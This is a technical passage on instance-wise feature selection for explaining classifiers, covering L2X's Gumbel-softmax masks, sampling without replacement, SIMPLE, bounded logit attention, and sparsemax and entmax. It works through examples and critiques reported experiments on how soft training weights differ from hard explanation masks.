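Because a hard random choice gives the selector no usable gradient, Chen and colleagues replace it with Gumbel-softmax sampling. A softmax first turns the selector's scores into weights $p_i$. The program then draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, converts it into Gumbel noise and computes

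$$C_i=\frac{\exp\left((\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\right)},\qquad G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. If the program simply picked the feature with the largest $\log p_i+G_i$, it would pick feature $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. The softmax replaces that pick with a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that change smoothly with the scores. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 in all their experiments, which usually puts one of these numbers close to 1.

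For example, suppose the selector gives the words of "slow start, superb ending" weights of 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15. If the first draw of noise is 0.9, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, adding it to the log weights gives −0.30, −2.80, −0.79 and −1.40. "Slow" has the largest sum, despite having a lower weight than "superb", and the softmax gives 0.99, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.00. To select $k$ features, L2X makes $k$ independent draws, each with new noise. If the noise in the second draw is −0.4, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the softmax value for "superb" is nearly 1.

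Each word's entry in the soft mask is the largest value the word received in any draw, which here gives (0.99, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00). With the same noise and a temperature of 0.5, the mask would be (0.67, 0.02, 0.89, 0.08). L2X multiplies each word's vector by its entry and passes the results to the predictor, so the entries act as gates and have no fixed sum.

L2X's predictor never averages with the weights $p_i$, so truncation and flattening losses do not apply. With a weight of 0.05, the word "start" is usually almost absent during training and occasionally present at nearly full strength. To explain a prediction, L2X stops sampling and lists the $k$ features with the largest weights.

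### Why the weights are not inclusion probabilities

Independent draws can land on the same feature more than once. In the idealised version of the scheme, with hard draws instead of soft ones, a feature with weight $p_i$ is missing from the mask only if all $k$ draws miss it. Its inclusion probability is therefore

$$1-(1-p_i)^k$$

With four equal weights and $k=2$, each feature has probability $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$ of being in the mask. These four probabilities add up to 1.75, so the mask holds 1.75 distinct features on average. The average is below 2 because the second draw repeats the first a quarter of the time.

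The film review's weights give a larger shortfall because they are less even:

| Word | Weight | Inclusion probability, two independent draws | Inclusion probability, two draws without replacement | Twice the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| start | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| superb | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ending | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.64 | 2 | 2 |

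*Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) describes L2X's weights as inclusion probabilities. The top-k list is the same either way, because a feature with a larger weight also has a larger inclusion probability, but the difference matters to anyone who interprets the weights' values or applies a threshold to them. For example, "superb" has a weight of 0.50 but appears in three quarters of the masks.

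Independent draws also prevent the selector from returning a fixed list of features. A feature is certain to appear in every mask only if its weight is 1, and all other weights are then 0. Equal weights maximize the chance that $k$ draws return all of a particular set of $k$ features, but that chance is only $k!/k^k$, which is one half for two features and about 0.04 per cent for ten. Ten draws from ten equally weighted words yield only 6.5 distinct words on average, so a ten-word explanation is a mask that the predictor was almost never given in training.

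### Tests of the hard masks

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial datasets, each with ten random features of which only some determined the answer. In the XOR dataset, the answer depends on the product of the first two features, so "yes" is more likely when they have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ. Neither feature alone gives any information about the answer, so a method that scores features separately could miss both. L2X also gets little information from a draw that returns only one of them, which happens at least half the time in the idealised scheme. L2X still tied with SHAP and another method, DeepLIFT, for the best result.

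L2X outperformed all the other methods on two of the remaining datasets. In one, the answer depended on a nonlinear sum of four features. In the other, the first feature determined which four of the others mattered. On the last dataset, where the answer depended on the squares of four features, every method came close to the best possible result. Chen and colleagues gave L2X an advantage by setting $k$ to the true number of relevant features, which a user would rarely know.

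They scored each method by the median rank of the relevant features, which is a weak test on the switch dataset. Five features are relevant there, so a perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 5, with a median of 3. Ranking the switch last and the other four first also gives a median of 3. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) argue that methods like L2X tend to omit features like the switch. The predictor can infer the switch's value from which other features were selected, so selecting the switch as well adds little.

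On real data, Chen and colleagues measured post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original model gives the same answer with everything but the selected features blanked out as it does on the full input. Given ten words from each film review, where reviews averaged 231 words, a convolutional classifier gave the same answer over 90 per cent of the time. Given one sentence per review, a recurrent classifier did so about 84 per cent of the time. For images of handwritten 3s and 8s, each divided into 49 patches, the classifier gave the same answer 95.8 per cent of the time when given only four patches.

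These scores all come from hard masks. Chen and colleagues report no matching scores for soft masks, so their results do not show how much the two differed.

Chen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten selected words. The guesses matched the classifier's output 84.4 per cent of the time, slightly above the 83.3 per cent that an earlier study found for people reading whole reviews. With one selected sentence, the figure was 77.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues left out reviews that the workers judged neutral, which probably raised these scores.

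In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) repeated the word test with 30 students, 50 reviews and a different classifier. The students were right 83.0 per cent of the time when they chose a side, but judged 12.2 per cent of the word lists neutral or undecidable. Counting those as failures would lower the score to about 73 per cent.

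People may guess the classifier's label well from a selected list of words partly because the selector chose those words using the whole review. If the review is mixed but the classifier labels it positive, the selector can list only the praise. Ten words of praise would lead most readers to guess the classifier's label, even though they poorly represent the mixed evidence in the review.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this problem. When they trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor identified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, although no single pixel contains that much information. The selector receives the whole image, so it can choose one pixel position for a 3 and another for an 8, and the predictor can learn which digit each position stands for. A high score from L2X's own predictor is therefore poor evidence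 that the selected features support the answer. Post-hoc accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, because the original model never trained with the selector and so could not learn such a code. However, the original model was also not trained on inputs with most of their content blanked out, and it may respond to them unpredictably.

Vo and colleagues also found that L2X's lists depend on $k$ in ways that a user would not expect. For a review of a dance show, "amazing" was among the top five words when they trained L2X with $k=5$, missing from the top ten with $k=10$, and ninth with $k=20$. Each value of $k$ requires a new selector, and the number of draws changes which weights work best in training. Longer lists did not always preserve the classifier's answer more often. On film reviews, they preserved it 83.4 per cent of the time with five words, 84.8 with ten and 84.1 with twenty. Vo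 and colleagues were promoting their own method, which reached 99.6 per cent with ten words on the same classifier.

### Drawing without replacement

Xie and Ermon remove the duplicates by adding Gumbel noise to each log-weight only once and taking the $k$ largest results. This is equivalent to drawing features one at a time without replacement, so every mask has exactly $k$ features. During training, they replace this hard choice with their relaxed masks.

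Xie and Ermon illustrate the problem with the six-word review "read the book forget the movie". L2X could select ten words, enough to keep the whole review, but it kept only some of them, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Xie and Ermon's own selector kept all six. They blame L2X's repeated draws of the same word. Ten independent draws from six equally weighted words include all six only 27 per cent of the time.

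A top-ten list cannot contain duplicates, so repeated draws can affect it only through the weights the selector learns. Short reviews are also padded with blank filler so that every review has the same length, and a selector can give a padding position more weight than a real word. Vo and colleagues print several L2X lists that include padding.

With the rest of the system unchanged, the new sampling raised post-hoc accuracy from 90.7 to 91.7 per cent for ten-word explanations and from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent for one-sentence explanations. The one-sentence gain cannot come from avoiding duplicates, because only one sentence is drawn. It may be due to chance or to the choice of temperature, which Xie and Ermon tuned. Duplicates therefore seem to have lowered L2X's accuracy by about one percentage point at most on this task.

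*SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) goes further and gives the predictor hard masks throughout training. Its selector draws the masks by conditional Poisson sampling, a method from survey statistics that flips a weighted coin for each feature, conditional on exactly $k$ features being chosen. *SIMPLE* calculates the inclusion probabilities without listing every mask, by adding features one at a time. Choosing exactly $k$ of the first $n$ features means either choosing $k$ of the first $n-1$ and leaving out the $n$th, or choosing $k-1$ of the first $n-1$ and including the $n$th. Adding the probabilities of these two cases at each step gives the probability of drawing exactly $k$ features, and the derivatives of its logarithm give the inclusion probabilities.

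With four equal coins and $k=2$, each inclusion probability is exactly 1/2, compared with 7/16 in L2X. The gradient is still approximate, because the backward pass treats a change in the inclusion probabilities as if it were a change in the mask. Ahmed and colleagues report that their gradients had lower bias and variance than those of earlier methods, and that their explanations of beer reviews improved. Because the predictor trains on complete hard masks, it doesn't have to adjust to them afterwards.

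### From 0.96 to 0.5 on cats and dogs

Baumhauer and colleagues, who developed bounded logit attention as a competing method, reported the largest soft-to-hard gap for L2X. They trained L2X to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The selector had to choose 8 of the 49 square patches in each image, and a second network classified the masked image. Both used the same image-processing layers, taken from an existing network and kept fixed. The system classified 96 per cent of the validation images correctly with soft explanations and 50 per cent with hard explanations, which is what guessing would achieve on two equally common classes.

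This result shows that a system can perform well with soft masks even when the hard masks derived from them are useless to its own predictor, so checking only the soft score would not have revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues' 95.8 per cent on handwritten digits came from a different test, which checked whether a separate, fully trained classifier kept its answer on a hard-masked image. Baumhauer and colleagues tested whether L2X's own predictor gave the correct label.

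The test does not identify the cause. The selector may have chosen uninformative patches while the predictor relied on faint traces of the others or on a code in the weights, as in Jethani and colleagues' one-pixel experiment. Alternatively, the patches may have been informative, but the predictor may not have learned to handle images with the rest removed. Baumhauer and colleagues favour the first explanation because the selected patches looked meaningless to them, though they also warn that wishful thinking easily distorts such visual judgements. Jethani and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations with a predictor trained on randomly chosen patches. Such a predictor could help settle the question because it would have been trained with patches missing and could not have learned a code from the selector.

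The result is also weak evidence about L2X in general. Baumhauer and colleagues report one configuration, trained for three epochs (passes through the training data), with no repeat runs, although they repeated their later experiments 20 times. Vo and colleagues' tests show that L2X's settings can matter a lot. On a set of hateful and ordinary social media posts, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced how often the classifier gave the same answer on the ten selected words as on the full post, from 75.3 to 55.8 per cent. On film reviews, the same change raised agreement from 83.1 to 84.8 per cent, so the better temperature depended on the task.

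Baumhauer and colleagues also applied L2X after the image-processing layers, so that it selected among 49 feature vectors instead of blanking out parts of the photograph. On the same cats and dogs, this version averaged 97.7 per cent with hard masks, compared with 99.1 per cent for a classifier with no selection. L2X's sampling can therefore produce usable hard masks on this task. The collapse to 50 per cent occurred when the masks were applied to the photographs, before the fixed layers had processed them.

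## Bounded logit attention: equal weights for every selected feature

Baumhauer and colleagues designed bounded logit attention (BLA) to replace L2X, whose hard masks had failed in their test on photographs of cats and dogs. Like L2X, BLA trains with soft weights and reports a hard mask afterwards, but it makes no random draws, and the mask's size can vary between images. They designed the soft weights to approximate a normalised mask. They published the method in 2021 and presented a revised version in 2022 at a workshop on attention at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

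### From photograph to mask

BLA adds a selector to a common type of image classifier. In these classifiers, convolutional layers turn the image into a feature map, a grid of vectors that each describe one region. The network in the main experiments turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 locations. An ordinary classifier averages the 49 vectors with equal weights, and a final part called the head predicts the class from that average. In BLA, the selector sets how much each location counts, and the head serves as the predictor.

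The selector first gives each location a raw score by multiplying its vector $f_i$ by a learned vector $u$, which is the same for every location. It then replaces any score above zero with zero:

$$\ell_i=\min(u^\top f_i,\,0)$$

A softmax turns these bounded scores into soft attention weights, and the classifier pools the vectors with them:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(\theta\,\ell_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\theta\,\ell_j)},\qquad v=\sum_i q_i f_i$$

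Here $\theta$ is a constant, set to 0.1 in the reported experiments. A logit is a score that enters a softmax, hence the method's name. During training, the head receives $v$. After training, BLA builds a hard mask that keeps every location whose bounded score is exactly 0, and the head receives the plain average of the kept vectors.

Every location with a raw score of zero or more has a bounded score of 0, so its exponential is 1, the largest possible value. The selected locations therefore tie exactly for the largest weight, which almost never happens in an ordinary softmax. The mask consists of the locations with this largest weight, not the support of the weights, which includes every location as in any softmax.

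In the film review, suppose the selector's raw scores are 1.5 lower than the earlier ones, at 0.3 for "slow", −1.5 for "start", 0.8 for "superb" and −0.4 for "ending". The bounded scores are then 0, −1.5, 0 and −0.4. With $\theta=1$, the weights are 0.346, 0.077, 0.346 and 0.232, and the mask keeps "slow" and "superb". If the original scores were lowered by only 1, "ending" would stay above zero and the mask would keep it too. If they weren't lowered at all, no score would be negative and the mask would keep all four words.

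Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the output of an ordinary softmax. With the bound, however, the overall level of the scores determines how many features the mask keeps, so nobody has to choose a number $k$ in advance. The mask can be larger for a photograph of a large animal than for one of a small bird.

Equal weights still do not mean equal influence. With the two-word mask, "slow" contributes −1 to the pooled value and "superb" contributes 1.5.

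Whether a location is in the mask also depends only on its own raw score, which must be at least zero. Baumhauer and colleagues describe the softmax as a form of competition between locations. That competition affects how the selector learns $u$, but not how the hard mask is computed once training has finished.

A positive raw score gives the selector no gradient, because a small change in that score leaves the bounded score at 0. The selector can still learn from the unselected locations, since all locations share the same $u$. If all 49 raw scores are positive, the weights are uniform and the selector gets no gradient from that image.

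### The weight that stays outside the mask

According to Baumhauer and colleagues, forcing the selected features to have equal weights makes the soft and hard versions behave more alike. It does remove the flattening loss completely, because there are no differences left to flatten. The truncation loss remains, and its size depends on how far below zero the unselected scores lie. If the mask keeps $k$ locations, the weight on them is

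$$m=\frac{k}{k+\sum_{j\notin S}\exp(\theta\,\ell_j)}$$

where $S$ is the set of kept locations. Suppose the mask keeps 10 of 49 locations and the other 39 all have the same negative score. The results for $\theta=0.1$ are:

| Score of the 39 unselected locations | Weight on the 10 selected locations | Truncation loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22% | 2.18 |
| −10 | 41% | 1.28 |
| −30 | 84% | 0.26 |
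| −50 | 97% | 0.04 |

When the unselected locations score −1, the ten selected locations get little more than the 20 per cent of the weight they would get under uniform weights. At −10, the head trains on an average in which 59 per cent of the weight belongs to locations that the mask later marks as unused. The two versions match closely only when the unselected scores are around −50 or lower.

The constant $\theta$ causes most of this problem. The 2021 paper and the workshop version both call it a temperature, but their formulas multiply the scores by it. Softmax normally divides by the temperature, so multiplying by 0.1 is the same as using a temperature of 10, which spreads the weight out. If the program divided by 0.1 instead, unselected scores of −1 would be enough to put 99.98 per cent of the weight on the ten selected locations. The claim that the soft and hard versions match closely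 is therefore safe if the program divides by $\theta$, but doubtful if it multiplies by $\theta$ as printed.

Even with division, the mask would not match the softmax weights for locations that score just below zero. The mask rejects a location with a score of −0.01, while the softmax gives it nearly the same weight as a selected location. With multiplication, as printed, a location with a score of −1 has 90 per cent of a selected location's weight, and only locations that score below −46 have less than 1 per cent.

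BLA's soft weights satisfy the cap for fixed-size masks. Each of the $k$ selected locations has a weight of $m/k$, and no other location has more, so no weight exceeds $1/k$. The soft weights could therefore be an average of random masks that each keep $k$ locations. In the example with scores of −10, the random ten-location masks would include each selected location only 41 per cent of the time and each unselected one 15 per cent of the time. Each of the ten locations in BLA's reported mask would therefore be missing from most of the random masks.

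The training objective does not directly reduce the mismatch. Baumhauer and colleagues present the soft weights as a variational approximation to the normalised mask, which usually means minimising a divergence between two distributions. But their training minimises only the classification error, and BLA derives the mask from the soft weights afterwards. Training therefore favours pushing unselected scores far down only if doing so improves the classifier.

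### A threshold close to the average weight

One variant, BLA-T, discards small weights during training. The aim is to put more pressure on the selector to favour the locations that help to tell classes apart. Both versions of the paper print the pooled vector as

$$v=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i>\gamma]\,f_i$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise.

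This formula is probably a misprint. It adds up the vectors that pass the threshold without multiplying them by their weights, so the selector would have no usable gradient, as with any hard mask. The sum would also grow with the number of locations kept. Keeping the weights, as in $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i>\gamma]\,q_i f_i$, would fit the accompanying description of thresholding weights. It would also fit the results, because the trained selector's weights agreed moderately with an independent measure of importance on three datasets, which would be unlikely for an untrained selector.

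The default threshold is the average weight, $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of locations. Here that is 1/49, or about 0.0204. Selected locations have the largest weight, which can't be below the average, so the threshold removes only unselected locations unless all 49 tie. In that case, each weight is exactly 1/49, none exceeds the threshold, and the pooled vector is zero. In their main experiments, Baumhauer and colleagues used 0.98/49, or 0.02, which lets uniform weights through. They don't explain the change, but they probably made it to avoid a zero vector when all locations tie.

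In the example with ten selected locations and 39 others with scores of −10, each unselected location has a weight of 0.015. The threshold removes all 39, so training and testing use the same locations. But if ten of the 39 had scores of −1, each of those ten would have a weight of 0.030, against 0.034 for each selected location, and would pass the threshold. The model would then pool 20 locations in training, but the mask would include only 10 of them.

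If the program keeps the weights without rescaling them, thresholding also changes the length of the pooled vector. When the ten selected locations hold 41 per cent of the weight, the head trains on a vector 0.41 times their plain average. With the hard mask, it receives the plain average itself, which is 2.4 times as long. A longer vector tends to make the head more confident, even when the most likely class stays the same.

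### When no score reaches zero

The printed mask rule fails if every raw score is negative, because then no bounded score equals 0, the mask is empty, and the head has nothing to average. Baumhauer and colleagues do not discuss this case directly, but they report that in one failed variant, where all the scores were far below zero, the mask kept only the location with the largest score. This suggests that BLA's actual rule selects every location that has the highest bounded score, which gives the same mask as the printed rule whenever at least one raw score reaches zero.

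The failed variant used a global concept vector, an idea from an earlier attention design. It computed this vector from the whole feature map and added it to each location's vector before scoring, so that the selector could take the rest of the image into account. During training, the scores fell to around −1,000, and each mask kept only one location. Baumhauer and colleagues suggest that the concept vector let the selector "cheat" by becoming very certain about which location to select.

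The algebra offers a more specific explanation. If $c$ is the concept vector, the raw score is

$$u^\top(c+f_i)=u^\top c+u^\top f_i$$

The term $u^\top c$ is the same for every location in an image. When it is large and negative, it pushes every score below zero, where the bound has no effect, and the softmax cancels the shared term. The result is ordinary softmax attention, whose maximal set nearly always has one member. Subtracting 3 from every original score in the film review has the same effect. The scores become −1.2, −3, −0.7 and −1.9, the weights with $\theta=1$ return to 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15, and the mask keeps only "superb".

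The concept vector made the bound easy to get around during training, but BLA can fail this way without one. If the vectors in a feature map are similar enough, some choices of $u$ will make all their scores negative. The equal weights depend on training leaving several scores at or above zero, which the bound alone cannot guarantee.

Baumhauer and colleagues also tried giving each location an independent sigmoid gate, but abandoned the idea because the attention maps were poorly focused. They attribute the poor focus to a lack of competition between locations, which put too little pressure on the selector to choose among them.

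### Accuracy with hard masks

The smallest experiment used MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 11,982 for training and 1,984 for validation. Baumhauer and colleagues built a small network with three convolutional layers, added BLA with a threshold of 1/49, and trained the network and BLA together for three epochs. Over 20 runs, the average accuracy was 0.993 with BLA and 0.994 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

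They compare this with the 0.958 that Chen and colleagues reported for L2X on the same digits. The comparison favours BLA, because L2X had to choose exactly four patches, while BLA could keep any number of locations after the network had processed the whole image. The metrics also differ, since the L2X figure is post-hoc accuracy and the BLA figure is the share of correct predictions.

The main experiment used three sets of photographs: 23,262 cats and dogs, 20,580 dogs of 120 breeds, and 11,788 birds of 200 species. Baumhauer and colleagues took the convolutional layers from EfficientNet-B0, a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and kept them fixed throughout. They first trained 20 ordinary heads for each dataset, then added a randomly initialised selector to each head and trained again, for two epochs on cats and dogs and five on the other datasets.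 In one variant, BLA-PH, they froze the head and trained only the selector, using the same threshold as BLA-T. L2X-F is L2X applied to the 49 feature vectors.

The table gives averages over the 20 runs. Every figure for a model with a selector comes from hard masks. The loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct class, so confident mistakes increase it most.

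| Model | Accuracy: cats and dogs | Accuracy: dog breeds | Accuracy: birds | Loss: cats and dogs | Loss: dog breeds | Loss: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 99.12% | 83.57% | 67.94% | 0.024 | 0.531 | 1.299 |
| L2X-F | 97.67% | 77.30% | 64.51% | 0.080 | 1.404 | 2.324 |
| BLA | 99.02% | 82.34% | 67.22% | 0.035 | 0.836 | 1.781 |
| BLA-T | 99.05% | 82.69% | 68.01% | 0.074 | 1.132 | 2.151 |
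| BLA-PH | 99.02% | 82.65% | 66.50% | 0.056 | 1.065 | 2.171 |

On dog breeds, BLA lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy relative to the ordinary classifier, while L2X-F lost 6.3. BLA also came closer than L2X-F to the ordinary classifier on the other two datasets. Thresholding recovered part of BLA's loss on dog breeds. On birds, BLA's accuracy with thresholding was not significantly different from the ordinary classifier's. The models with trainable heads had an advantage because their heads started from the ordinary ones and trained for several more epochs.

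These accuracies are hard to interpret without the sizes of the masks, and Baumhauer and colleagues do not report an average size. A mask that keeps all 49 locations reproduces the ordinary classifier's average exactly, so a selector could match that classifier's accuracy by keeping nearly every location, and its masks would explain very little. L2X-F has to discard a fixed number of locations from every image, so some of BLA's advantage may come from keeping more locations.

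The losses rose much more than the accuracies fell. On dog breeds, BLA's loss was 57 per cent higher than the ordinary classifier's, and BLA-T's was more than twice as high. Baumhauer and colleagues call the increase from thresholding curious and do not explain it. One possible cause is that thresholding changes the length of the pooled vector. If the head trains on shortened vectors and then receives full-length averages, it will be overconfident, which raises the loss without necessarily changing the predicted class. BLA-PH could have a similar problem. Its head originally learned from averages over all 49 locations, and averages over a few distinctive locations may produce more extreme outputs.

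The large effect of thresholding also hints that the program multiplied the scores by $\theta$, as printed, rather than dividing by it. Dividing by 0.1 would usually have left almost no weight on the unselected locations, so thresholding would have removed little. If the program did multiply, BLA without a threshold trains with considerable weight outside the mask.

BLA-PH's accuracy did not differ significantly from BLA-T's on any of the datasets, but it varied far more from run to run. On birds, the standard deviation across runs was about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for BLA-T. That variation makes a difference hard to detect, so the 1.5-point drop in average accuracy on birds may be real.

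In BLA-PH, the frozen head had learned only from averages over all 49 locations, but it classified dog breeds from the selected locations almost as accurately as before. A head can evidently stay accurate after a large change in the weights, so good accuracy with hard masks is weak evidence that the soft weights were close to those masks. The paper does not report the same models' accuracy with soft weights, which would be needed to measure the soft-to-hard gap. The results do rule out a failure like L2X's on cats and dogs.

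Baumhauer and colleagues also trained three models on ImageNet, using about 1.26 million photographs in 1,000 categories for training and 50,000 for validation. Accuracy was 0.469 for the ordinary classifier, 0.458 for BLA and 0.525 for BLA with thresholding. The improvement from thresholding is large, but each model was trained only once, for two epochs. An accuracy of 0.469 is also low for a classifier with layers already trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the head needed more training. Thresholding may have helped an undertrained head learn faster, in which case the advantage could disappear with longer training.

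### What the method makes faithful

Baumhauer and colleagues argue that a built-in explanation gives accurate insight into part of the model by construction, whereas people always have to question whether an explanation added afterwards reflects what the model computed. They are right about the pooling step, because when the classifier uses the hard mask, the head receives only the average of the selected vectors. Changing an unselected vector cannot affect the prediction as long as its score stays below zero.

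Pooling also prevents the kind of encoding that let L2X's predictor identify digits from the position of a single pixel. BLA's head receives an average that does not record which locations went into it, so the choice of positions alone cannot convey information to the head, although the vectors may encode position to some extent.

The guarantee does not extend to the pixels behind each location. Convolutional layers mix neighbouring regions, so a selected vector can contain information from parts of the image that the mask appears to exclude. In the small MNIST network, each location in the final layer can draw on an area of 32 by 32 pixels, which is larger than the whole 28 by 28 image. A mask that keeps only the central location would look like a small square in the middle of the digit, but the vector there could depend on every pixel.

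Baumhauer and colleagues use the usual display, which enlarges the 7 by 7 mask and lays it over the photograph. Each location then appears to stand for only its own square of 32 by 32 pixels, although pixels outside that square can also influence it. They note that a designer could instead highlight all the pixels that can influence each selected location. That display would show more accurately what the head might have used, but it would often cover so much of the image that viewers would learn little from it.

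The guarantee also depends on using the mask to make the prediction. Baumhauer and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep an existing classifier, train only a selector, and show the selector's masks alongside the original predictions. In that setup, the classifier still averages all 49 locations, so the masks are ordinary post-hoc explanations whose faithfulness has to be tested.

### Agreement with LIME

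To test this use, Baumhauer and colleagues compared BLA-T with LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. For each validation photograph, they covered 1,000 random combinations of the 49 square patches and recorded how the ordinary classifier's output changed. They fitted a linear model to these results to give each patch an importance score. They used a rank correlation to measure how similarly LIME and BLA-T ranked the patches.

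They did the same for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that derives a heatmap from the feature map and the gradient of the output. BLA-T agreed with LIME less than Grad-CAM did on cats and dogs, more on dog breeds, and much more on birds:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM and LIME | BLA-T and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Dog breeds | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Birds | 0.08 | 0.37 |

These correlations are moderate, and LIME's scores are only estimates. The test also used BLA-T's soft weights, not its hard masks. The selected locations all tie for the highest weight, so the correlation depends partly on how the selector ranks the unselected ones. A good correlation could come from that ranking, which is lost when the weights become a mask.

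### What 62 volunteers preferred

Baumhauer and colleagues also asked 62 unpaid volunteers to compare explanations. Each question showed a photograph, the predicted class and two highlighted versions of the image. The researchers told participants that the highlights marked the parts of the image on which two systems had based their decisions, and asked which system behaved more reasonably. They could also answer that the two were equally reasonable. Each person answered four questions for every combination of dataset and comparison, or 36 in total.

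| BLA-T compared with | Chose BLA-T | Chose the alternative | Equally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| L2X-F | 53% | 22% | 24% |
| A BLA-T mask from another image | 79% | 6% | 13% |

The volunteers clearly preferred BLA to Grad-CAM, and Baumhauer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that BLA will be a useful tool. The preference is evidence of plausibility, since the volunteers had no information about what either system had computed and were told to assume that both sets of highlights were accurate. A mask that neatly covers the animal would look reasonable even if the classifier had relied on the background. The smaller preference over L2X-F may partly reflect mask size, since a fixed number of locations will be too many for some animals and too few for others.

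When BLA-T's masks were compared with masks from other images, only 6 per cent of answers favoured the mismatched mask, so BLA-T's masks depend on the photograph. The selector also probably did not keep nearly every location, since such masks would look much the same on every image. But a selector that only found the animal in each photograph would pass this check too, even if the parts it highlighted did not distinguish a briard from another breed.

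## Sparsemax and entmax: attention with exact zeros

Bounded logit attention makes the selected weights equal but leaves some weight on every other feature. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed as a replacement for softmax, instead gives many features a weight of exactly zero and leaves the remaining weights unequal. The support (the set of features with nonzero weight) is then usually smaller than the whole input, so a researcher can report it as a hard mask without choosing a number $k$. Truncation loses nothing because the dropped weights are already zero, but flattening the remaining weights can still lose a good deal.

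### Subtracting a threshold from the scores

Sparsemax returns the distribution that lies nearest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p\in\Delta}\|p-z\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the list of scores and $\Delta$ is the set of all distributions over the features. With three features, this set is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one feature. The scores usually lie outside the triangle, and the nearest point is often on an edge or at a corner, where at least one weight is zero.

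The nearest distribution has a simple form:

$$p_i=\max(z_i-t,\,0)$$

The threshold $t$ is the one number that makes the weights sum to one. For example, the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 1.9, which is 0.9 too much. Subtracting 0.3 from each would fix the total but leave the third feature at −0.2, so that feature gets zero. The other two add up to 1.8, so subtracting $t = 0.4$ from each gives the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0). Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

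Martins and Astudillo's algorithm for finding $t$ implies a short test. A feature belongs to the support if the differences between each higher score and its own add up to less than 1. The second feature is in the support because only the first score is higher, by 0.2, while the third is not, because the other two scores are higher by 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6.

In the film review, the scores were 1.8 for "slow", 0 for "start", 2.3 for "superb" and 1.1 for "ending". Sparsemax gives "slow" a weight of 0.25 and "superb" 0.75, so the support is the two-word mask from the earlier examples. Within the support, the difference between two weights equals the difference between their scores. Here a difference of 0.5 gives "superb" three times the weight of "slow". The mask alone doesn't show which word has more weight. Making the two weights equal loses 0.19 bits and lowers the pooled value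 from 1.75 to 0.5.

Like softmax, sparsemax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives at least one word a nonzero weight even when every word in a review is irrelevant.

When a selected word's score rises slightly, the pooled value changes at a rate equal to that word's value minus the plain average of all the selected values. Pooling with the normalised mask gives this same average. For "superb" the rate is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The network therefore predicts with unequal weights, but the gradient for the scores weights the selected words equally. A small change in an unselected word's score has no effect, which can leave training stuck.

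### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

Entmax is a family of functions with a setting $\alpha$ that controls how readily weights become zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), which applies entmax to transformers that read long inputs, gives the formula as

$$p_i=\max\left((\alpha-1)z_i-t,\;0\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $t$ again makes the weights sum to one. At $\alpha=2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. A common choice is 1.5, which halves each score, subtracts the threshold, sets negative results to zero and squares the rest.

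With the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, 1.5-entmax gives 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08, so the third feature keeps a little weight. In the film review it removes one word where sparsemax removes two:

| Function | slow | start | superb | ending | Words in the support | Pooled value | Pooled value with equal weights on the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
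| 1.5-entmax | 0.31 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 3 | 1.37 | 0.67 |
| Sparsemax | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.50 |

The same four scores produce three different lists. A designer who uses one of these functions doesn't choose $k$, but the choice of $\alpha$ still affects the list's length. *Sparse and Continuous Attention Mechanisms* (Martins, Farinhas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the support of sparsemax and entmax varies from input to input. A list can therefore be short for a blunt review and long for a mixed one.

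### When the weights become exactly equal

As the temperature falls, softmax only approaches a uniform distribution over the maximal set. Martins and Astudillo prove that sparsemax reaches it at any temperature $T$ that satisfies

$$T\le \text{gap}\times\text{number of tied features}$$

where the gap is the distance from the top score to the next one down.

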